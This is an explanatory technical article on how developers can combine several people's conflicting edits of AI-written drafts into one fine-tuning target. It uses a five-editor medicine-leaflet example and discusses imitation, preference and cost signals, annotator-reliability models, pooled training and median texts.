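# Combining conflicting human edits into one training target

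## How several people's edits become one training target

Language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next, now write first drafts of medical notes, translations, emails and computer code. People correct those drafts before using them, and developers can train the model on the corrections. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that these corrections cost little to collect because people make them to get a result they need, whereas developers usually have to pay annotators to compare a model's outputs.

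A draft is the model's output before anyone changes it. An editor is a person who changes the draft, and an edit is a single insertion, deletion or replacement at one place in it. The edited text is the whole text after one editor has finished. The training target is what developers train the model to match or maximise. It may be a single text, a set of probabilities over several texts, or a score.

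Deciding where one edit ends and the next begins is partly a choice. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a study of clinicians' corrections to AI-written notes, defines an "atomic edit" as the smallest change in the text that comes from a single intent. Under this definition, changing "he" to "she" in two places would count as one edit. The drawback is that the intent has to be guessed, because comparing two texts shows only which words changed. Jeong and colleagues used a language model to guess it. Counting each changed place as a separate edit requires no guess, but it can split changes that only make sense together.

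Developers can use the edited text as the training target when a draft has a single editor, with some reservations. When several people edit the same draft differently, someone has to decide what the model should learn from the whole set of edits.

### A leaflet with five editors

Suppose a model drafts this advice for a medicine leaflet:

> This medicine is safe. Take it twice a day. Ask your doctor if you feel unwell.

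Edit A changes "safe" to "safe for most adults". Edit B adds "with food" after "twice a day". Edit C replaces "if you feel unwell" with "before you start". Each text has a three-digit label that shows whether it contains edits A, B and C, in that order. A 1 means the edit was made and a 0 means it wasn't, so the unedited draft is 000.

| Editor | Edits | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 | This medicine is safe for most adults. Take it twice a day. Ask your doctor if you feel unwell. |
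| 2 | B | 010 | This medicine is safe. Take it twice a day with food. Ask your doctor if you feel unwell. |
| 3 | C | 001 | This medicine is safe. Take it twice a day. Ask your doctor before you start. |
| 4 and 5 | A, B, C | 111 | This medicine is safe for most adults. Take it twice a day with food. Ask your doctor before you start. |

Each of the three edits appears in three of the five editors' versions, but only two versions contain all three. The edits change different words, so all eight possible combinations read as normal English. Any conflict between the editors is over words that some changed and others left alone.

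The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Counted in words, edit A takes three insertions and edit B two. Edit C keeps "you" and takes three operations, which replace "if" with "before", replace "feel" with "start" and delete "unwell". Editors 4 and 5 therefore each made eight word changes to a draft of sixteen words. Counting A, B and C as one change each is often simpler. The distance between two texts is then the number of digits in which they differ, so 100 and 010 are two apart, and 000 and 111 are three apart. The choice of unit can change a comparison, since editor 2 stayed closer to the draft than editor 1 when counting words but equally close when counting edits.

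### Three signals in one edit

Misra and colleagues observe that an edit contains three training signals that researchers had mostly studied separately: a text to imitate, a preference for the edited text over the draft, and a cost. The data consist of *n* triples (*x*, *y*, *y′*), where *x* is the request, *y* is the draft and *y′* is the edited text. π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a model π answers *x* with *y*.

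Imitation takes the edited text as a sample of what the model should have written. Training looks for the model that gives the edited texts the highest average log-probability:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{\log \pi(y'_1\mid x_1)+\dots+\log \pi(y'_n\mid x_n)}{n}$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and it works well if the edited text is a good answer that the model could have reached from its input. But in a collection of 30,000 patient encounters, Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. A clinician may add a recent test result or something the patient said off the recording. Learning to copy such additions teaches the model to make up plausible details.

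Jeong and colleagues could not publish the real edits, so they tested the danger with simulated edits to hospital summaries and trained three small models to imitate the edited versions. All three models then wrote summaries that were closer to what clinicians had written but less accurate when checked against the patients' records. One model's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the researchers reversed the unsupported edits before training, most of the loss in accuracy disappeared. In the leaflet, editor 2's "with food" would be an unsupported edit if the editor knew it from a source the model never saw.

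The preference signal asks less of the edited text, which only has to be better than the draft. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, argue that edits should be a reliable source of such preferences. An annotator who compares two finished translations has to judge between them, while an editor creates one of the two and knows that it should be the better one. Misra and colleagues use a standard method, direct preference optimisation, with this objective:

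$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,g_i(y'_i)-g_i(y_i)\,]\bigr),\qquad g_i(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x_i)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_i)$$

Here π_ref is the model that wrote the drafts, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that sets the scale. The quantity *g* compares a text's probability under the new model with its probability under π_ref. The objective increases as *g* for the edited text rises relative to *g* for the draft.

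Preference training uses only the gap between the draft and the edited text, which causes trouble when the edited text is itself poor. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Amazon. Translators had corrected an older system's output and stayed close to its wording, but a newer model already wrote better translations on most counts. Preference training can then raise the probability of an edited text that is worse than the newer model's own output. On English-to-Hindi translation, imitation raised the share of passages that passed all seven quality checks by 1.8 percentage points, and standard preference training made no measurable difference. The paper's own objective raised it by 14.9 points. This objective lowers the probability of both the draft and the edited text, the draft more strongly, while keeping the newer model close to its own answers. The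 edits contained useful information, mostly about style and fluency, even though the edited texts were poor targets for the newer model to copy.

The cost signal is the amount of editing. Let *c* be the edit distance between draft and edited text. Developers first fit a function *f* that predicts this cost from the request and the draft:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i,y_i)-c_i\bigr)^2$$

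They then train the model to write texts with a low predicted cost, with a penalty for straying from the old model:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\bar f(x,y)+\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The average is over the requests in the data and the texts the new model writes in reply. f̄ is a cautious version of the fitted function. For each text, it takes the highest cost that any predictor consistent with the data would give. Misra and colleagues concede that computing it is impractical in general. The signal is also coarse, since adding "with food" and adding "with wine" both count as two words.

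Their theory gives a reason to expect imitation and preference training to produce different results. The error bound they prove for imitation includes a term that does not shrink with more data. That term grows with the distance between the old model and the best one, and it shrinks if editors often go straight to the best answer. The bound for preference training has no such term, but it relies on data that cover the relevant texts and on the assumption that editors move towards better texts more often than away from them, in a fixed proportion.

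To test this, Misra and colleagues had one language model edit summaries and emails written by another. The simulated editor had a hidden list of preferences and corrected each draft to satisfy either all of them or a random few. The score was the number of word changes a thorough editor still had to make after training, divided by the length of the draft. The researchers left out the cost method because it was hard to implement. On summaries, imitation cut the score from 0.95 to 0.54 after training on thorough edits, but only to 0.93 after training on partial ones. Preference training on partial edits cut it to 0.83. On emails, preference training did better than imitation with both kinds of edits. Training several models and choosing among them for each request, based on how much editing each had needed so far, gave the smallest worst-case shortfall across all four conditions.

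None of these formulas identifies the editor. Misra and colleagues allow the data to come from one person or many, and model all the editors with a single probability distribution over edited texts. In the leaflet example, imitation uses four different texts as answers to the same request. The preference signal consists of five pairs, each ranking an edited text above 000. The editors all agree on that ranking, but no pair compares 100 with 010 or either of them with 111. The draft's edit costs are 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3. Their mean, 1.8, measures how unsatisfactory the draft was but doesn't indicate what should replace it. So a developer who used only preferences or costs might not notice that the editors had disagreed.

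### Passages that an editor left alone

Editor 1 left "Take it twice a day" unchanged. The edited text would be the same whether editor 1 thought the sentence was right, never thought about food, or ran out of time.

Training methods commonly assume that users approve of the words they leave unchanged. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) builds this assumption into its training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The method lines up the draft with the edited text word by word. The loss is −log *p* for each draft word the user kept, where *p* is the model's probability for that word, and −log(1 − *p*) for each word the user deleted or replaced. Training therefore makes kept words more likely and the others less likely. In the paper's example, a user changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", so training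 raises the probability of "patient" and "aspirin" and lowers that of "takes", "one" and "daily".

*Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption about whole responses. Its method decides which of a model's answers are worth sending to a costly editor, and it treats an answer that comes back unchanged as confirmed. Misra and colleagues treat an unchanged draft as an "empty edit" with a cost of zero.

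Careful readers probably miss things. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked the errors in machine translations, and some later checked their own marks without being told whose they were. They added 30% more marks for Chinese to English and 41% more for English to German, and deleted only about a tenth of their earlier ones. Agreement between separate groups of raters also rose after rechecking, which suggests that many of the added marks identified real errors. The percentages may not apply to people who rewrite a text for their own use, since the translators were only marking errors.

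Omissions are probably the worst case. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that they may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is absent. Edits A and B both supply missing words. Still, approval shouldn't be dismissed altogether, since the same review reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

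Editors may also stop before changing everything they would like to. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in long answers. When four people marked the same 100 items, their agreement on exact passages was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues do not take this as evidence of active disagreement, since nobody had told the annotators to mark every flaw, and they might well have endorsed each other's marks if asked. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by asking the annotators about each other's marks.

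An edit can also be read more cautiously. *Learning from partial correction* (2017) formally models an expert who looks at a prediction with several components and either accepts all of it or corrects just one component. A correction gives the learner the right value of that component, and the learner infers nothing about the rest. On this reading, editor 1's text supports edit A and contains no information about B or C.

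The choice between these readings matters where one editor left a passage alone and another changed it, but nobody objects to most of the words in a draft, so it hardly matters for those. Edit B has three editors for it, and the other two count against it only if leaving a passage alone means approving it. The same goes for A and C. The five texts would be the same under either reading, so we could learn which count is right only by asking editors 1, 2 and 3.

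### Six views on the target

Developers and researchers have proposed six ways to turn several people's edits into one training target. They disagree partly about whether the edits reflect errors or taste, and partly about which target trains the better model.

- Find the one right text: a correct version exists, and editors who depart from it have made mistakes.
- Average the edits: every editor's text counts, and the model should learn from all of them.
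- Keep the edits most people made: an edit goes into the target if more than a set share of the editors, usually half, made it.
- Keep a model for each editor: the system infers what each person wants from that person's own edits, and nobody has to accept a common text.
- Apply a voting rule: combining edits is a collective decision, so developers should choose a rule whose properties they can state and defend.
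- Have the editors settle the conflict: the people who disagree look at one another's changes and agree on a text before the model trains on it.

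## The view that one text is right and disagreement is error

A recording of speech contains particular words, and two people who write down different words at the same point can't both be right. The same is true of much proofreading. For example, "recieve" is a misspelling whatever the editor thinks. On this view, editors are like instruments that measure the same quantity with different amounts of noise, and the developer's job is to work out the true text from their edits.

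Agreement figures give the view some support. For *CrowdSpeech and VoxDIY*, Pavlichenko, Stelmakh and Ustalov (2021) paid almost 4,000 people to transcribe more than 60 hours of English audiobook recordings, with seven people transcribing each recording. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the English transcripts scored between 0.77 and 0.86, while an older collection of crowd translations from Japanese scored only 0.37 to 0.42. Their explanation is that ideal transcribers could agree perfectly, whereas ideal translators might still choose different wordings.

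Some of that agreement comes from rules, though. Pavlichenko and colleagues told the transcribers how to format their text, and removed punctuation and capitals before comparing. A request for a "verbatim" transcript doesn't specify whether to write down every "um" and false start. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) compares four human and two machine transcripts of the same 27 recordings of African American English to measure such differences. So "the right text" usually means the right text under conventions someone has already chosen. This only slightly weakens the view that one text is right where a publisher has a detailed style guide.

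### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from patient records. Several doctors may take a history from the same patient and write down different answers, and nobody can look up the true one. If we knew the true answers, we could count each doctor's mistakes. If we knew how often each doctor made mistakes, we could work out the most probable answers. Dawid and Skene's method alternates between the two:

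1. Guess the true answer to each question, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each person's answers with these guesses to estimate that person's error rate.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to people with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

With edits, the question is whether a given edit belongs in the text. An editor who makes the edit is answering yes, and on the simplest reading, an editor who leaves the passage alone is answering no.

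Suppose we already know how reliable three editors are. The first gives the right answer 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time. The first makes the edit and the others don't. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, and each editor is equally reliable on both, then an editor with reliability *r* gets this weight:

$$w=\ln\frac{r}{1-r},\qquad \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}=2.20,\qquad \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}=0.41$$

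The first editor's weight of 2.20 exceeds the other two's combined 0.81, and the first editor's edit has an 80% chance of being right. It would take six editors as weak as the other two to outvote the first.

The full model has a separate error rate for each true answer. Let π_k be the share of items whose true answer is *k*, and let θ_{j,k,y} be the chance that person *j* answers *y* when the truth is *k*. For an item with true answer *z*, to which person *j* answered *y_j*, the model gives

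$$\Pr(z=k\mid \text{answers})\ \propto\ \pi_k\prod_j\theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

The starting share π can have a large effect on a label's probability. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through a case in which two of three annotators choose the first label, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.11. This is partly because the third annotator is more accurate and partly because only one item in five has the first label. With equal starting shares, the probability would be 0.34.

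Separate error rates also help with interpreting the passages that an editor left alone. If an editor makes half of the edits a text needs and 2% of those it doesn't need, each edit they make has a weight of ln(0.50/0.02), or 3.22, in its favour. Leaving a passage alone has a weight of only 0.67 against an edit, because this editor often misses needed edits. An untouched passage then counts as weak evidence of approval, which seems more sensible than treating it as full approval or ignoring it.

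In practice nobody knows the reliabilities at the start, and with little data, small early differences between the estimates can keep growing. Suppose three editors decide whether to make each of ten possible edits. The first departs from the majority once and the other two depart from it four times each, which gives reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Weighting the editors by these reliabilities reverses the majority's answer on the one edit where the first editor stood alone. The other two now match the current answers on only five of the ten edits, which is no better than chance, so their weight falls to zero. From then on the first editor decides everything. The actual algorithm works with probabilities instead of firm guesses, but in this example it gives nearly the same result.

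More items make such accidents less likely. Paun and Simpson (2021), in *Aggregating and Learning from Multiple Annotators*, report results on 800 pairs of sentences, where annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. The Dawid-Skene model gave the right answer for 743 pairs, three percentage points better than a majority vote. But *AGORA* (2026), which combines scores from language models acting as judges, reports that Dawid-Skene needs several times as many items as its own method to reach the same accuracy, even when the assumptions of both hold.

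### From single edits to whole texts

Dawid-Skene works when people choose from a short list of answers. Two people who rewrite a paragraph seldom produce identical texts, so there may be no repeated answer to count. Researchers have therefore measured how far apart the answers are instead of checking whether they match.

The simplest method picks the most central text, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. In the leaflet, counting A, B and C as one edit each, the texts of editors 1, 2 and 3 are each two edits away from every other text. The text that editors 4 and 5 share has an average distance of 1.5, so the method picks that one. The result is fragile, because without editor 5 the four remaining texts would all be two edits apart and none would be the most central.

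Li and Fukumoto (2019), in *A Dataset of Crowdsourced Word Sequences*, added reliability to this idea in a method called RASA. An encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each item, RASA averages the vectors to estimate where the right text lies. It then gives each person *k* a weight

$$\beta_k=\frac{\chi^2_k}{\sum_i\lVert e_{ik}-\hat e_i\rVert^2}$$

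where e_{ik} is the vector of that person's text for item *i*, ê_i is the estimated right position, and χ²_k is a statistical factor that increases with the number of texts the person wrote. People whose texts lie close to the estimates get more weight, the method recomputes the averages with these weights, and the loop continues until the numbers settle. RASA finally returns the submitted text nearest to the estimate. A later version, HRRASA, also considers how close each text is to the others for the same item.

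Li and Fukumoto tested RASA on three collections of English translations by Japanese speakers. They scored each chosen text from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the English version in the bilingual corpus that supplied the Japanese sentence. RASA scored higher than choosing the most central text on two collections (0.235 to 0.217 on one of them) and lower on the third (0.252 to 0.263). The best available translation for each sentence would have scored between 0.36 and 0.50, so both methods often passed over a much better text.

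Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, built on earlier work by Braylan and Lease to develop a version for any kind of answer that has a distance measure. Their main model places the answers to each item as points in space, so that the distances between points match the distances between answers. The centre of the space stands for the truth. The model pulls answers towards the centre if they cluster together or come from people with low estimated error, then selects the nearest one. In simulations, this weighting brought little or no gain and sometimes did harm when there were fewer than five people per item, as there will be for many edited drafts. With five or more people of widely varying skill, it raised the score on one task, marking body parts in images, from 0.70 to 0.86.

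Pavlichenko and colleagues compared several methods on their transcripts. The figures below are word error rates, which count the word changes needed to correct a transcript per 100 words of the true text. The Russian recordings are synthetic speech.

| Method | English, clearer | English, harder | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transcript at random | 18.89 | 27.28 | 7.09 |
| RASA | 8.60 | 15.67 | 2.22 |
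| HRRASA | 8.59 | 15.66 | 2.20 |
| ROVER | 7.29 | 13.41 | 1.92 |
| T5, trained to combine transcripts | 5.32 | 10.46 | – |
| Best single transcript each time | 4.32 | 8.50 | 0.70 |

The last row is the best possible score for any method that picks one person's text, and reaching it would require knowing the correct transcript. Any method of combining transcripts does far better than picking one at random. ROVER, which lines up the transcripts and takes a majority vote on each word, beat RASA and HRRASA, the two methods that estimate reliability. Pavlichenko and colleagues point out that RASA and HRRASA were designed for translation, and RASA beat ROVER on two of the three translation collections.

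There are probably two further reasons. RASA has to return one person's transcript with all its mistakes, while ROVER can take the right words from several. The researchers had also already screened out the weakest transcribers, which left less for reliability weights to correct. Only 64% of people passed an entrance test on ten recordings, and later checks blocked those whose error rate reached 35%.

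T5, a language model trained on sets of transcripts paired with the true text, did even better without any information about who wrote each transcript. This is good evidence for the view in transcription, although the method depends on having true texts to learn from.

### Senior reviewers and language models

A developer can also pay an expert to decide. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) did this in *MuCGEC* for about 7,000 sentences by learners of Chinese. Three trained native speakers corrected each sentence independently, following 30 pages of guidelines. A senior reviewer then rejected or repaired wrong corrections and could add new ones. These editors had to redo rejected work but could complain if they thought the reviewer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues found the resulting discussions very helpful.

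The review found many errors in the editors' submissions. The researchers scored the submissions against the final approved texts using F0.5, the usual measure in grammar correction, which gives more weight to precision (the share of changes made that are right) than to recall (the share of needed changes that are made). The average score was 72.12 out of 100. The best of the 15 busiest editors scored 82.34, and the one who corrected the most sentences scored 68.32. In a sample of 300 rejected corrections, 56.7% had left some errors in place, 32.3% had introduced new ones and 11.0% had changed the meaning. Leaving errors in place was the most common fault, which supports treating an untouched passage as weak evidence.

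Yet the reviewers approved an average of 2.3 versions of each sentence, and only 21.8% of the sentences with errors had a single approved correction. Zhang and colleagues had decided against requiring just one, because a reviewer who receives several equally acceptable corrections has no good way to pick the best. Most sentences therefore still had more than one right answer after experts removed the mistakes, even in proofreading, where the view ought to be strong.

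Language models can now serve as cheaper reviewers. Li (2024), in *Human-LLM Hybrid Text Answer Aggregation for Crowd Annotations*, gave GPT-4 ten crowd translations of a Japanese sentence and asked it to infer the original and write a new translation. This cost less than one cent per sentence, compared with about 36 cents for people doing the same job. On the word-overlap measure, GPT-4 beat RASA on one of the three collections (0.273 to 0.254) and lost on the other two (0.218 to 0.238, and 0.214 to 0.234). Li also selected from a pool of the original translations and the new ones by people and GPT-4, which raised the best score on the first collection to 0.300 but made almost no difference on the others. Running GPT-4 again didn't help much, because its five versions of an answer were nearly alike even at different randomness settings.

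A language model that settles disagreements may also add content that was in none of the answers it was given. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) reports how often this happened when a model adjudicated between other language-model annotations of opinions in text. On a simpler task, 94% of its outputs copied an existing annotation. On a more detailed one, 53% were copies, 14% recombined existing elements and 33% contained an element found in none of the annotations. The adjudicating model had access to the source text, so some of these additions may be improvements. But a developer who trains on them is training partly on the adjudicator's own answer, and can no longer describe the target as a combination of the editors' work.

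*WenetSpeech-Yue* (2025), a collection of Cantonese speech, restricts the language model more. Speech recognisers produce the transcripts, a vote combines them, and a language model then makes the smallest necessary corrections, with access to all the original transcripts.

### A consistent minority

Dawid-Skene, RASA and the distance models all estimate how reliable a person is from how close their answers are to other people's. This works if mistakes are scattered, but goes wrong when one person differs from the rest for a reason.

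Suppose a pharmacist edits leaflets with four other people. The pharmacist always adds advice about food where it is relevant, and the others never do. If 40 of every 100 possible edits concern food, the pharmacist can match the consensus on at most 60, which gives a reliability of 0.6 and a weight of 0.41. An editor who matches it on 95 gets a weight of 2.94. The pharmacist's lower weight also reduces their influence over spelling and grammar. If 70 of the 100 edits concerned food, the pharmacist's reliability would be 0.3 and the weight −0.85, so each edit the pharmacist made would count as evidence against that edit. Passonneau and Carpenter present this property as a strength, since someone who is always wrong is as informative as someone who is always right, but it is a strength only if the consensus is right.

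Li and Fukumoto acknowledge a related problem with RASA, which can rate weak translators as good when many of them make similar mistakes. They suspect this is why it was outperformed on one of their datasets. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed with one another but were wrong. In a simulation by Braylan and colleagues, most people were poor at analysing the grammar of sentences, and the model rated those who made the most errors as the most reliable.

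The standard reply is to measure reliability on items with known answers. Braylan and colleagues replace each person's estimated error with the average distance between that person's answers and the known ones. In the grammar simulation, this reversed the ranking, so that the better people ranked highest. With a tenth of the items set aside as known, it gave the best result on two of the three real translation collections. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the same approach to two language-model classifiers, using 400 human labels to set their starting error rates before running Dawid-Skene on the rest.

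Braylan and colleagues' method takes extra work, because everyone has to answer some of the known items and experts usually have to prepare them. Small samples also give rough estimates of accuracy. If an editor gets 80 out of 100 items right, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. An editor's spelling score may also be a poor measure of their judgement of medical advice, so the known items need to resemble the edits in dispute.

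Someone also has to write the answer key. In the pharmacist's case this is fairly easy, because the key writer can check the medicine's official product information to see whether patients should take it with food. A key based on that information would restore the pharmacist's weight and lower everyone else's. But if one editor changes "unwell" to "poorly" and another changes it to "ill", there is nothing to look up, and a test on such items would measure how closely each editor's taste matches the key writer's. Braylan and colleagues themselves advise combining answers only when the task is more objective than subjective, the instructions are clear and the annotators share no strong bias.

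## The view that every edit should count: averaging

When editors split between "poorly" and "ill", a developer who keeps only one of the words discards a good answer. Averaging lets every editor's text influence the target, but the developer must choose what to average: the training loss over the editors' texts, the amount of editing a candidate text would need, a number such as the desired length, or the weights of separately trained models. These choices can produce very different results, even with the same five editors.

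### Training on every text

Pooled training means training one model on every editor's text without recording who wrote which. Let *p*(*y*) be the share of editors who wrote text *y*, and π(*y*) the probability that the model gives it. The average log-probability, which imitation training maximises, splits into two parts:

$$\sum_y p(y)\log\pi(y)=\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)-\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

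The first part doesn't depend on the model. The sum after the minus sign measures how far the model's probabilities are from the editors' shares. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. So the best possible model writes each text as often as the editors did. For the leaflet, it writes 111 with probability 0.4, and each of 100, 010 and 001 with probability 0.2.

An ordinary language model can match these shares because each word it writes depends on the words before it. Three of the five editors made edit A, so the model makes it with probability 0.6. Two of those three also made B, so B follows A with probability 2/3. Both of them also made C, so C then follows with probability 1. The model therefore makes all three edits with probability 0.6 × 2/3 × 1 = 0.4. If it skips A, it imitates only editors 2 and 3, and makes either B or C but never both.

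Some grammar-correction systems predict edits instead of writing out the whole text. If such a system decides independently at each place whether to edit, it makes each edit with probability 0.6. The table compares the two kinds of model. The last column gives the average edit cost, explained below in the discussion of the median text.

| Text | Editors who wrote it | Probability, word by word | Probability, places decided independently | Average edit cost |
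|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 2 | 0.400 | 0.216 | 1.2 |
| 110, 101, 011 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0.144 | 1.4 |
| 100, 010, 001 (each) | 1 | 0.200 | 0.096 | 1.6 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0.064 | 1.8 |

49.6% of the second model's outputs are texts that no editor wrote. This does little harm in the leaflet, where all eight combinations read normally. But if some editors had changed "This medicine is" to "These tablets are", a model that chose the noun and the verb independently could write "These tablets is".

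The way developers arrange the pool also affects how much each editor counts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Utilization of Multi-Reference Training Data for Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, worked with learners' sentences, about 48% of which had more than one correction. The usual method treats every correction as a separate training example, so a sentence with four corrections counts four times as much as a sentence with one. They also tried averaging the loss over each sentence's corrections, which gives every sentence the same weight and scored slightly higher in their tests. Both methods have the same ideal result for any single sentence, but removing duplicates changes that result. If the leaflet data contained each distinct text only once, all four texts would get a probability of 0.25, and editors 4 and 5 together would have only as much influence as editor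 1 alone.

The best argument for pooled training is that it discards no edits. The pharmacist who lost influence by differing from four colleagues keeps a fifth of the probability here. Developers can also see the spread of opinion in the trained model, which should give "with food" a probability of about 0.6. And nobody has to decide which editors are reliable.

Averaging can also remove editors' incentive to misreport what they want. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied people who choose between pairs of outputs. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of the outputs, and that the model will face the same kinds of requests in use as in training. Under these assumptions, they prove that training on everyone's pooled choices affects people's welfare in the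 same way as picking an annotator at random for each request and following that person's choice. If people choose consistently, no annotator can gain by misreporting, because a person's answer matters only when that person is picked, and then it decides the outcome. The same reasoning applies to pooled edits if the model samples its output. Editor 1's text comes up one time in five, so editor 1 does best by submitting the text they want.

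But a random draw doesn't account for how much people care. Suppose four editors slightly prefer a leaflet without a certain warning, and the fifth knows that some patients need it badly. The model would leave the warning out 80% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss in total welfare from random draws has no upper limit in such cases. They found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, including ones about kidney allocation and language-model responses. Even so, some of the 2,387 annotators in the language-model data did worse under pooled training than they would have if the model had chosen at random.

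Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, similarly object that standard preference training assumes all preferences are equally strong, so common but weak preferences can outweigh rare but strong ones. A model trained this way tended to fit the preferences of education groups with fewer annotators less well than the average suggested. Their method lets the strength of preference vary and estimates its distribution from the data. Estimating strength from edits would probably be harder, since the size of an edit doesn't show whether the editor considers it a nicety or a medical necessity.

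Pooled training also copies mistakes. If one of five editors writes "recieve", a model that fits the pooled edits perfectly will write it a fifth of the time. Liu and colleagues believe that many corrections in their learner data fix only some of a sentence's errors, and a model trained on the pool also learns to leave errors in place. So the averaging view is unconvincing for spelling and much of grammar, and more plausible when the editors' texts are all acceptable.

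### When users see only one text

A user who asks for a leaflet normally gets one text. If the system always chooses the most likely text, it writes 111 every time, although three of the five editors wrote something else. Their versions still have a share of the probability after training, but the system discards them when it chooses what to write.

Developers often compromise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely words. Halving it squares the probabilities at each choice and rescales them to sum to one. The probability of 111 then rises from 0.40 to about 0.55, and that of each single-edit text falls from 0.20 to about 0.15.

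Sampling at the full temperature keeps the shares intact, but two patients with the same medicine could get different advice, and 40% of leaflets wouldn't mention food. Such variation seems acceptable for a choice between "poorly" and "ill", but not for medical instructions.

Choosing the most likely text also gives editors a reason to misreport again. Suppose editors 1, 2 and 3 each want the output to be as few edits as possible from the text they prefer. If all five editors are honest, 111 wins, and it is two edits away from what each of these three wants. If the three agree to submit the draft unchanged, 000 wins with a share of 0.6, and it is only one edit away from what each of them wants.

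This may explain an apparent conflict in the research. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a result that annotators can gain by misreporting, because reward models implicitly combine their choices like a Borda vote, which scores each option by how often it beats its rivals. Wojtowicz and colleagues find no such gain in the case described above, but their model picks answers at random in proportion to people's choices. If a system instead always picks the output with the highest reward, a small change in the scores can change the answer completely.

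### The median text

The second kind of average concerns the cost of editing. Misra and colleagues define the expected cost of a text as the average edit distance between that text and what people would turn it into. For the leaflet, suppose each editor *j* would turn any draft into their own text *y′_j*. The average cost of a candidate *y* is then

$$\bar c(y)=\frac{d(y,y'_1)+\dots+d(y,y'_5)}{5}$$

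where *d* is the edit distance. The text that minimises this average is the median text. Editors 1, 2 and 3 would each undo two edits in 111, and editors 4 and 5 would undo none, so its average cost is 6/5, or 1.2. This is the lowest figure in the table. Each edit is in three of the five texts, so including it puts the output at odds with two editors and leaving it out puts it at odds with three. Counting words instead of edits raises the costs to 3.2 for 111 and 4.8 for the draft, but 111 is still the median text.

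The median text can be one that nobody wrote, unlike the most central submitted text. If three editors submitted 110, 101 and 011, the total distance from 111 to their texts would be three edits, while the total from any of the submitted texts would be four.

A more serious doubt is whether editors would always restore their own version. Editor 1, shown 111, might leave "with food" and "before you start" in place. The average cost of 111 would then drop to 0.8, or to zero if editors 2 and 3 also accepted it. The data contain edits to only one draft, 000, so the cost of every other text is a guess about what people would do.

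Cost training also treats the spread of opinion differently from pooled training. With Misra and colleagues' penalty for straying from the old model, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{-\bar c(y)/\beta}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the old model found all eight leaflets equally likely and β is 0.2. The trained model would write 111 with probability 0.39, close to the 0.4 from pooled training. But each two-edit text would get 0.14 and each single-edit text only 0.05. The model would often write combinations that nobody chose, because they are cheap to correct on average, and it would seldom write the texts of editors 1, 2 and 3. So cost training suits a developer who wants to reduce the total amount of editing, and pooled training suits one who wants to preserve the range of views.

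### Averaging a number

Developers may also turn each edit into a number, such as the length the editor wants, and train the model towards a single value. Suppose five editors want leaflets of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 180 words. The mean, 80, minimises the average squared distance to these lengths, while the median, 60, minimises the average absolute distance.

An 80-word text is longer than four of the editors want and less than half as long as the fifth wants. An even split shows the problem more clearly. If half the editors want a 50-word summary and half want a 150-word explanation, the mean is 100 words, which may be too long for a summary and too short for an explanation. Pooled training would avoid this by producing some texts of 50 words and some of 150. The mean length would still be 100 words, but no single text would have to be that length.

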